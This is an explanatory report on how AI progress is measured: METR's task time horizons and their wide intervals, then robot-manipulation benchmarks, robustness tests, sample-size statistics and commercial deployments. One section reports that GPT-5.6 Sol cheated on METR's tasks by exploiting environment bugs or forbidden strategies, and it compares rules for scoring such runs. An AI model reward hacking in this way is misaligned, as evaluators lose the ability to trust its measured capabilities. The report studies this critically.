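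In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't show how reliable a model is. He points out that models still have plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. The 80% horizons grow at nearly the same pace, which answers part of the objection, but they aren't independent evidence. METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

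*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate makes progress look too slow, because people often fail long tasks too. Only about half of METR's human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. It suggests that comparing AI with people at each task length would be fairer, but concedes that this would require better human baselines than METR has.

### Why the intervals widen at the top

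The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. It is so wide because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. By a rough calculation, doubling the length of a task near the horizon lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points, so an error of ten points in the success rate on long tasks would roughly double or halve the horizon.

Suppose the 31 longest tasks were the only evidence and Opus 4.6 succeeded on about half of them. The choice of tasks alone would make that success rate uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so the horizon could be anywhere from 3.5 to 41 hours. METR's calculation uses the whole suite but has the same problem. Some of its resampled suites contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. The fitted curve then stays above 50% until far beyond 30 hours, and there are no tasks that long to lower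 it.

Running the same tasks more times would help very little, since most tasks give the same result on every run. Adding longer tasks helps more, and METR has added some in TH2. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities they evaluate are getting harder to measure.

### How to score a run that cheated

METR describes a model as cheating, or reward hacking, when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. As a result, the model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

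Suppose an agent tries a task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails three times and cheats five times. The table shows the agent's success rate under three scoring rules, along with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
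| Leave them out | 40% | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, because the agent did not do the task. This can underestimate ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded on them as often as it did in its honest attempts. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

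The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of rule can shift the estimate by about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

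Cheating could also distort the trend if it becomes more common. Under the standard rule, newer models would lose credit on tasks they could have solved honestly, while cheating that METR failed to detect would raise their horizons. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so changing the harness could change the horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

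### The long trend and the recent acceleration

Time horizons have clearly grown. GPT-4's was a few minutes, and even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is five hours. Errors in the human completion times, a different choice of curve, or leaked tasks might each account for a factor of two, far too little to explain that growth. The approximate pace is also fairly certain for software tasks like METR's. On TH1.1, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means horizons become about five to 11 times as long each year. A single model's horizon is much less certain, so a claim that a model can do "12-hour tasks" should always include the interval.

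The evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker because it covers fewer doublings. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, less than a year apart, the measured horizon doubled every 97 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time could be from 76 to 134 days. A doubling time of 134 days would mean no acceleration compared with the trend since 2023. Lee also doubts that anyone can tell whether the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

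Other measures give some support for an acceleration. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three metrics, though these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have focused their training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's investigation inside Anthropic. On the company's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

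The evidence for acceleration depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi finds the acceleration convincing but accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. Naam argues from company data that agents are improving more slowly at real research than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

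Forecasts are even more fragile, because they depend on the shape of the trend as well as its recent slope. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the TH1.1 results. All four matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

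## How is progress in robot control measured?

Researchers mostly measure progress in robot control by success rates on fixed sets of tasks. Nobody seems to have built a time horizon like METR's for robots that handle objects. Robot success rates are much harder to collect than software scores because a robot makes one attempt at a time, and afterwards a person has to put the objects back, judge the result and sometimes repair the arm. A software agent can attempt a task hundreds of times at once, each time starting from an identical copy of the files.

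Small differences in how testers place objects can change a robot's measured success rate. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model's success rate on the same task, with the same objects, can range from 0% to 100%. Three kinds of tester ran two of the tasks. People who had collected the training data tried to place the objects as they had during training. Newcomers, who had only read the instructions, got unstable results. The model's developers got better results because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the objects there, while seeming to place them at random.

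Success rates also depend on the equipment setup. Arkhangelskiy (2026) found that moving a camera and a storage bin relative to each other changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points on *PhAIL*, a benchmark from the company Positronic Robotics. Laboratories with different arms, grippers and cameras therefore can't compare their success rates directly.

### What simulated benchmarks score

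A simulator can reset a scene instantly and always knows where every object is. LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed to study whether robots can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, has 130 simulated tasks in four suites:

- LIBERO-Spatial has ten tasks, all of which involve putting a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction says which one to move by describing its position.
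- LIBERO-Object has ten tasks, each with a different object to pick up and place.
- LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks with the same objects in the same layout, but different goals.
- LIBERO-100 has 90 short tasks and ten long ones that mix all these demands.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm, so a policy can train on the same tasks it is tested on. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) reports plain success rates on the first three suites and the ten long tasks, which is now a common way to use LIBERO.

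The scorer checks a list of conditions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl inside. The rollout ends in success as soon as both are true. The scorer gives no partial credit if the policy opens the drawer but drops the bowl beside it, and it doesn't deduct points for knocking over everything else on the way to completing the task.

According to a survey by Arkhangelskiy, the developers of OpenVLA, an open robot model, ran 50 simulated rollouts per task. A ten-task suite would then take 500 rollouts, and a score of 98% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an audit that found many claimed improvements on LIBERO were not statistically significant.

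CALVIN tests whether a policy can do several short tasks in a row. It gives the policy five instructions, and the score is the average number completed before the first failure. If every instruction is equally hard and the outcomes are independent, a policy that averages 4 out of 5 has a success rate of about 93% per instruction, not 80%.

BEHAVIOR-1K tests robots on much longer household activities and gives partial credit for the share of goal conditions the robot has met by the end. A robot that puts three of four plates in a cupboard gets credit for three, but would get zero under LIBERO's rule.

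### Checking simulators against real robots

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated scenes called SimplerEnv, uses two metrics of agreement. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the simulator misranks the policies.

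Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real rollouts, and in 50%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated rates is 0.87, even though every simulated rate is far too low. The simulator also ranks the third policy above the second, although the second does five points better in real rollouts. The rank violation is the largest real gap among each policy's wrongly ordered pairs, averaged over the policies. In this example it is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.3 points.

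SimplerEnv ranked the policies correctly on all but one of the tasks for Google's robot. It worked best when the simulated images closely matched the real camera's view, because some policies are sensitive to small visual differences. *PolaRiS* (2025) takes this matching further. A user scans a real room, robot and objects, and the software reproduces their shape and appearance with thousands of tiny flat discs.

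Checks of simulation against reality can rest on little evidence. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both. In the Toyota Research Institute's study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, policies did better on real robots than in simulation on the mug task. They also did better at putting a kiwi in the centre of a table, and the team could not explain why.

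A good correlation therefore justifies using a simulator to choose between policies, but a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation may succeed at a different rate on a real robot.

### Blind tests and shared robots

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions use the same type of robot arm but choose their own tasks and arrange their own objects, rather than all testing the same scene. A central server picks two policies at random, and the evaluator does not know which they are. The evaluator runs one, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which they preferred and explains why.

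To turn these preferences into a ranking, the researchers start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

probability that A beats B = logistic(θA − θB)

A policy that leads another by 1 in ability wins 73% of their comparisons. This formula assumes that every comparison has the same conditions, but a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden groups of tasks to the formula, and estimate each group's difficulty and each policy's strengths within it from the preferences alone.

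RoboArena's evaluators made 612 comparisons of seven policies. As a check, they also ran every policy on every task and treated the resulting ranking as the truth. RoboArena's ranking was closer to it than the rankings from conventional tests at a single site. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticizes RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), evaluators' freedom to choose test conditions also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one factor, such as the lighting. A ranking also can't show whether the whole field has improved, since it stays the same if every policy improves equally.

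RoboChallenge tests each robot-control model on fixed tasks. Yakefu and colleagues put ten robots of four types online. Participants keep their models on their own computers, request camera images over the internet and send back movement commands. To reset a scene, a tester moves the objects until the live camera image matches an earlier photograph overlaid on it. The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The main weakness of RoboChallenge is that the organizers cannot verify which model is controlling the robot. They acknowledge that a participant could even have a person steer it.

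The Toyota study has the most careful controls. It tested whether a policy trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one does better than a policy trained only on that one. For each starting arrangement, an operator ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which, and restored the objects between runs. Changes in the light or wear on the robot therefore affected all the policies about equally. Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped an apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.3% of the answers.

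The fine-tuned policies did better overall. On five complex real tasks, success rates differed by a statistically significant amount on only two, but the share of milestones completed did so on four. With the same number of rollouts, partial credit can reveal differences that a pass-or-fail score misses.

The team aimed for tasks with success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how capable robots are in general. The statistics also cover only one trained copy of each policy, and retraining could produce a better or worse one.

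### What each measure hides

A success rate doesn't show how a robot fails. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, a policy succeeded 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of its 200 runs the arm never left its starting position. An engineer would treat this very differently from 89 near misses. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) recommends publishing the success rate together with several other measures and descriptions of the failures.

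Partial-progress scores show how far the robot got, but they depend on how the designers allocate points. In RoboChallenge's drawer task, the arm earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning to its starting position. The policy π0 scored 50 out of 100 over ten rollouts without opening the drawer once, which is the score a policy would get for completing only the first two steps every time. Each retry loses half a point, so an attempt that succeeds after several retries can score lower than one that fails with few or none.

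Throughput is the amount of work done per hour, so it takes speed into account. Arkhangelskiy had policies move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and compared them with a person steering the same arm. To calculate relative speed, he divided the person's average time per item by the policy's, counting each item the robot lost as four minutes.

| Policy | Items placed within 30 seconds | Speed relative to the person | Chance of beating the person's time | Runs with a safety stop |
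|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 47% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 13.3% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 44% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 2.0% |

Each policy leads in at least one column. ACT is often fast when an attempt goes smoothly, but it loses more time when something goes wrong. π0.5 and GR00T perform too similarly to rank. These relative speeds overstate how well the robots compare with people, because the baseline is a person steering a robot arm, and a person using their own hands would be faster.

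A robot can also reach high throughput with frequent human help, so companies may count human interventions per hour. That measure favours slow robots. Suppose one robot moves 40 items an hour and needs help twice, and another moves 200 and needs help four times. The first has half as many interventions per hour, but it needs help every 20 items, while the second needs it every 50. Neither figure shows whether help means pressing a button or spending ten minutes picking up spilled parts.

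### How many rollouts are enough?

Suppose a robot succeeds in eight rollouts out of ten. The simple formula for a 95% interval gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better with small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 rollouts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. The robot might be almost ready to use, or it might fail half the time. According to *Physical AI*, even after 20 successes in 20 rollouts, the true rate could be as low as 83.2%.

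Comparing two policies takes far more rollouts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

7.85 × (p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

rollouts. To tell an 80% policy from a 90% one, that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.01, or about 200 each. If a rollout and its reset take three minutes, the comparison takes 20 hours of robot time for a single task.

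Researchers usually run few rollouts, or trials, when they test a robot. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. *NoTVLA* (2025) used 20 real rollouts per task and omits confidence intervals to keep its tables compact, though it warns that they are wide. The numbers were still small in 2026, when *RoboDojo* used ten real rollouts on each of 18 tasks.

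| Work | Real rollouts per task and policy | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Yakefu and colleagues | 10 | ±31 points |
| *RoboDojo* | 10 | ±31 |
| *NoTVLA* | 20 | ±22 |
| Arkhangelskiy | about 35 per object | ±17 |
| Toyota team | 50 | ±14 |

Averages over many tasks are more precise than results on a single task. On Table30, π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of 300 rollouts and π0 in 28%, a gap too large to be chance. π0.5 failed all ten attempts at watering a plant, but its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 31%. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran 50 rollouts on each of 54 task variants and found that with only six per variant, the overall score would usually have fallen between 30.7 and 38.5.

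These calculations assume that rollouts are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so one job can affect the next. Its designers say researchers must therefore treat each whole run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs.

Better statistical methods can also reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare policies. According to *Physical AI*, a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. Arkhangelskiy compares the full distribution of completion times, which distinguished ACT from both π0.5 and GR00T with 25 to 30 rollouts per object, when success rates could not. This comparison shows that two policies differ, but someone still has to decide whether speed or reliability matters more. Toyota's methods have also begun to spread. For example,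 *Memory Without Curation* (2026) adopts its statistical reporting.

### Why human time fits robots poorly

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks that are harder for the machine the longer they take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the odds of failure rise by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of human time.

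Robot tasks may well miss that mark. Yakefu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people can do without training. π0.5 stacked three bowls in all ten rollouts, but never managed to press three coloured buttons in the right order. A person does either in seconds. Averaged over five sets of results, success depended heavily on what the task involved:

| Type of task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
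| The camera sees the same image at different stages | 5% |
| Soft objects, such as towels | 8% |
| Precise positioning | 18% |
| Repeating a skill at least three times | 22% |
| Simple picking and placing | 42% |
| All 30 tasks | 22% |

The models failed on the first type of task because they received only the current image and kept no record of which stage they had reached. Tasks that repeat a skill take a person longer, but they were no harder than average for the robots. The top two rows cover only three tasks each, so their percentages are rough.

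It's also unclear which human time to use as a baseline. Human hands are faster and more sensitive than a gripper, so timing a person working by hand partly measures the difference in bodies. Timing someone who steers the robot removes that difference but adds the awkwardness of the controls. *RoboDojo* uses operators with more than 1,500 hours of practice as its human reference. *Roboclock* (2026) uses some human times as deadlines. The easiest limit in its tourniquet task is 24 seconds, the time trained medical staff take.

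In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian see robotics as a promising field for a similar scale, but warn that human time may not be the best basis for it. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) fits a METR-style trend to average scores on six tasks instead of human time, and finds that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. The period covers only about two doublings, and a score with a maximum cannot keep doubling, so the 54-day figure isn't comparable with METR's doubling time.

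## Are robots becoming more autonomous outside the settings they were trained and tested in?

Robot policies have almost no room left to improve on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark. By October 2025, scores above 90% were common enough that *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) questioned what they meant. A year later, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2%, close to a best reported result of 98.6%. If both used the usual 50 rollouts on each of 40 tasks, the two results differ by eight rollouts out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. These policies train on demonstrations of the same 40 tasks, so their scores are weak evidence that they could work in a different kitchen, or even with a different camera angle.

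The BEHAVIOR Challenge is much harder. In this yearly competition, organized by Stanford researchers, a simulated two-armed robot on a mobile base does household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A person steering the robot averages about six minutes per chore. Teams get 200 recorded demonstrations of each chore. The organizers report full-task success and the Q-score, BEHAVIOR-1K's measure of partial credit.

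The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the 2025 results, which the organizers still label provisional. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) list the official 2026 results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. Their own team, IF1001, came second that year. All scores in the table come from hidden test arrangements.

| Year | Team and rank | Tasks | Full-task success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
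| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective, 1st | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2025 | Comet, 2nd | 50 | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| 2026 | The North Star, 1st | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 | IF1001, 2nd | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 | Cyber, 3rd | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| 2026 | XYRobot, 6th | 100 | 28.9% | 0.484 |

The best success rate almost quadrupled from 2025 to 2026, and the sixth-placed team in 2026 did more than twice as well as the 2025 winner. A Huawei team called The North Star came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%.

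The 2025 and 2026 results are not exactly comparable, because the organizers added 50 new tasks and four new scenes. The new tasks may be slightly easier, since He and colleagues' system completed 43.8% of rollouts on them and 38.1% on the old ones in the public test arrangements. But its score on the old tasks is more than three times the 11.2% that the 2025 winner scored on the same tasks, even though the time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, at least on this benchmark.

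The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allow one rollout per test arrangement and forbid teams to assemble a submission from their best attempts. Results from He and colleagues show how much such selection can raise a score. Their system averaged 40.9% over three rounds on the public arrangements. The figure rose to 55.2% when they took the best result for each task from all their earlier evaluations, and to 79.5% when they took the best result for each arrangement. So some version of the system had managed nearly 80% of these arrangements at least once, but no single version came close to doing so reliably.

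### A simulated result reported as a household one

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read yearly survey from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, states that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", compared with 89.4% on RLBench, another simulated benchmark. It describes a wide gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes.

The 12% seems to come from a simulator rather than from real homes. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, which covers the report, traces it to the top team's 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, the winning score in the 2025 challenge. Both numbers therefore come from simulators. The difference between them shows that long, varied chores are harder than short tabletop tasks, but not how much performance drops between a simulator and a real home. The 12% is also out of date, since the best success rate on these chores is now 48%.

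### How closely the 2026 entries fit the test

BEHAVIOR's hidden tests rearrange the objects but keep the same list of tasks, and teams build their systems around that list. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the policy that won in 2025. It receives a learned code for one of the 100 tasks instead of a written instruction, so it can't be given a task outside the list. A model by He and colleagues does take written instructions, but they also trained 17 sets of additional weights for it, each for a group of five or six tasks that all start in different rooms or houses. They also added rules, specific to each task and stage, for when the gripper may close.

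This kind of tuning is legitimate in a competition, but it means the rise from 12% to 48% mostly measures how well robots complete long chores they have already trained on.

A single change in the arrangement can be enough to make a policy fail. Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 system had a Q-score of 0.757 on cooking bacon, one of its better tasks, but its 2026 successor scored zero. In seven of the ten test arrangements, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm below its height in every training demonstration. The team thinks the lower shelf probably contributed to the failure, although the policy also scored zero in the other three arrangements.

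Across the 50 older tasks, the team's Q-score still rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Team members reviewed videos of ten of these tasks from both years and labelled the reason for each failure, splitting an episode between reasons if it had several:

| Reason for failure | Episodes in 2025 | Episodes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor dexterity, such as a missed grasp | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
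| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Much of the improvement in ordering probably came from a change in the training data. The human operators had often kept moving the robot after finishing a chore, and the 2025 policy learned from those leftover movements. The team cut them out for 2026. Dexterity did not improve by this count, though the team notes that more rollouts now reach the difficult grasps.

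The new policy also recovers from mistakes more often, even though the training data contained no examples of recovery. In one rollout, it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it put a bin down too early, then placed a can directly into it without the usual step of picking the bin up again. Larchenko and colleagues attribute this to the wider variety of situations in 100 tasks. These rollouts are some of the better evidence that policies can go beyond replaying their demonstrations, but they are selected examples, with no count of how often recoveries succeed.

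### Moving the camera, the robot or the objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests the same 40 LIBERO tasks under changed conditions. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants, each changing one of seven things: the camera's position or angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise, or the object layout. A policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

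The table has results for five of the seven changes. OpenVLA is the open model from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT is a 2025 version with an improved training method. MCF-Proto comes from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto, May 2026 | ΔWAM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
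| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

OpenVLA almost never succeeded after a change in the camera or the starting pose, as you would expect from a policy that has memorized movements. If it has learned to move the arm a certain way when a bowl appears at a certain place in the image, that movement is wrong once the camera shifts. The movement is also wrong if the arm starts somewhere else, because reaching the same bowl then takes different commands. MCF-Proto reduces the problem by expressing movements relative to a local frame, which it sets based on the camera images, so that similar grasps produce similar commands wherever they happen.

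The 2026 models have different weaknesses. ΔWAM performs well from a new starting pose but loses about 40 points when someone rearranges the objects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that loses less than two points with new lighting, backgrounds or image noise, but falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. Its average over all seven changes is still close to 70%, so an engineer who saw only the average might mount the camera a little differently and end up with a robot that hardly works.

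According to *LIBERO-PRO*, LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorization, with little understanding of the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's results on reworded instructions partly support this. In the LIBERO-Object suite, where each task has its own target object, the policy succeeded on 99.0% of the reworded instructions. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them, it succeeded on 53.2%. The policy could apparently recognize many tasks from the scene, but often needed the original wording when it had to rely on the instruction.

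Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so a policy that ignores instructions can still pass if the task can be inferred from the scene alone. ΔWAM's 91.2% is therefore a good result but not conclusive evidence that it follows instructions. A stricter test would keep the scene the same and ask the robot to do something it had never done there.

The overall scores here weight the seven types of change equally, as *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* appears to do. (The LIBERO-Plus paper weights them by their number of variants, which lowers OpenVLA-OFT's total from 71.4% to 69.6%.) OpenVLA scores 16%, OpenVLA-OFT 71% and MCF-Proto 82%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which dates from April 2025, scores 85%, and ΔWAM could match it only by solving nearly every variant with a new background or a noisy image. Robustness therefore rose steeply between the models of 2024 and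 those of early 2025. Since then, MCF-Proto and ΔWAM have made large gains on particular types of change without clearly raising the overall score.

Different teams ran these tests. LIBERO-Plus has also been public for a year, so researchers may have picked designs that do well on it, even if they never trained on its variants. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer robustness benchmark from November, compares each policy with its own score under normal conditions in the same harness. This makes it easier to tell a fragile policy from one that was weak to begin with.

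### Language models in control

Larchenko and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the robot on 14 tasks where their robot policy did badly. Astra first practised on training arrangements, where it could restore the scene after a mistake and check which goals it had met, and wrote notes for later use. During the test it had only those notes, its practice conversation and the robot's normal sensors. It wrote short programs that measured where objects were and set one target at a time for the gripper or the base, and ordinary control software worked out the joint movements.

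On these 14 tasks, Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The comparison is biased towards Astra because the team chose tasks where it had done better in trials or where the policy's score could not fall any lower. The team also moved practised sessions to training arrangements that were new to those sessions, which is more relevant to unfamiliar settings. Over the last two days, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded.

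In a separate system that He and colleagues cite, Astra attempted each of the 100 chores once and completed 37%, close to the third-placed team's 39.6%. With 100 attempts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

No real household could use such a controller yet. The simulator pauses while Astra computes, and in Larchenko and colleagues' tests an episode typically took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. The system that attempted all 100 chores took over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per chore, including preparation. Astra also had trouble with pouring and precise placement.

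Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, test planning separately from vision and movement. A model directs one to three simulated robots by choosing from ready-made skills such as "take" and "put", which other software then carries out. The 99 missions need between 10 and 90 successful skills. Each also has versions in which something goes wrong or changes along the way:

- a grasp fails, or the robot's detector misses an object
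- the user changes a rule or an assignment after work has begun
- the user interrupts one job with another and wants the first one finished later
- several of these happen in the same mission

Without disturbances, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 25 of 34 single-robot missions and 26 of 35 multi-robot missions. All the leading models did worse with disturbances. In multi-robot missions, GPT-6.1 Sol resumed and finished an interrupted job in 12 of 21 cases. With so few cases, its true rate could be from about 37% to 76%. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on the benchmark's training examples, resumed none of its 12 interrupted jobs. It completed 73% of the shortest missions and 22% of the longest, with and without disturbances combined.

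Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model built for robot planning, also did worse as missions got longer. Its success rate fell less when skills failed than when the user interrupted. This may be partly because the model gets an immediate report when a grasp fails but no reminder of an unfinished delivery.

These rates are for planning alone. A physical robot would also have to find the objects and grasp them, and poor dexterity was still the most common cause of failure in Larchenko and colleagues' review.

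### Homes, laundries and warehouses

Most of the evidence from real settings comes from companies that sell or develop the robots. Rivière and Denain collected this evidence for Epoch AI in February in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026). They judged 11 industrial and household tasks and found only one in full commercial use, which was picking and moving varied items in warehouses. They rated two of the six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom, as working in the laboratory, and the other four as less advanced.

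Physical Intelligence makes the strongest claims about robots working in unfamiliar homes. It trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, then had it tidy bedrooms in others. The company reports that the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes, though the robot often failed on its first try. Its later model, π0.6, can fold 50 previously unseen items in a new home. The company's robots also succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of harder tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. For most of these tasks, it collected less than nine hours of new training data.

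Google DeepMind's demonstrations are narrower. Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged cables into a computer's front panel and unplugged them, and another DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person would to lace a shoe. Rivière and Denain do not report the number of trials for either, and the shoe demonstration did not include other shoes.

The records of longer operation all involve repetitive jobs:

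| Company and job | Amount of work | Reported result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins | over 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% success | none |
| DYNA Robotics, folding towels for ten commercial clients | over 200,000 in three months | 99% passed quality checks | no figure |
| Figure, sorting packages | one uncut hour | 95% accuracy, four times slower than a worker | no figure |
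| Loki Robotics, cleaning offices and campuses | eight-hour shifts for over six months | no success rate | remote operators in many unusual cases |

DYNA's 24-hour run is impressive, with no interventions and about five failures in 850 napkins. But if interventions occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as one every eight hours, and a company can choose which run to publish. DYNA also puts the robot at about 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies a slow human baseline of about a minute each.

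The towel deployment is stronger evidence because customers received the towels. But without the number of robots or interventions, it doesn't show how long a robot works alone. Loki's robots have the longest record of work in buildings that other people use, and they still relied on remote operators for many situations they could not handle.

Warehouse robots are the most reliable. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put their success rates above 99%. Amazon's Vulcan picks thousands of kinds of item at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. It works in an area without people and can barely move from its place. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first. Both companies get a high level of autonomy by limiting what can change around the robot. Nobody can limit change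 that way in a family's kitchen, and Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main obstacle for robots in general.

### How steep is the trend?

In simulation, robots are improving quickly. The winning score on BEHAVIOR rose from 12.4% to 48.2% between two competitions, which in log-odds is as large as a rise from 50% to 87%. Another gain of that size would bring next year's winner to about 86%, but two competitions are far too few for a forecast. The gain also partly reflects many teams learning to exploit the demonstrations and rules of this particular challenge.

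Evidence of a trend on real robots is fragmentary. π0.5 clearly beat its predecessor π0 on RoboChallenge's 30 tasks, but these are two models from one company. RoboArena is a better test of unfamiliar situations because evaluators choose their own tasks, but it only ranks policies against each other.

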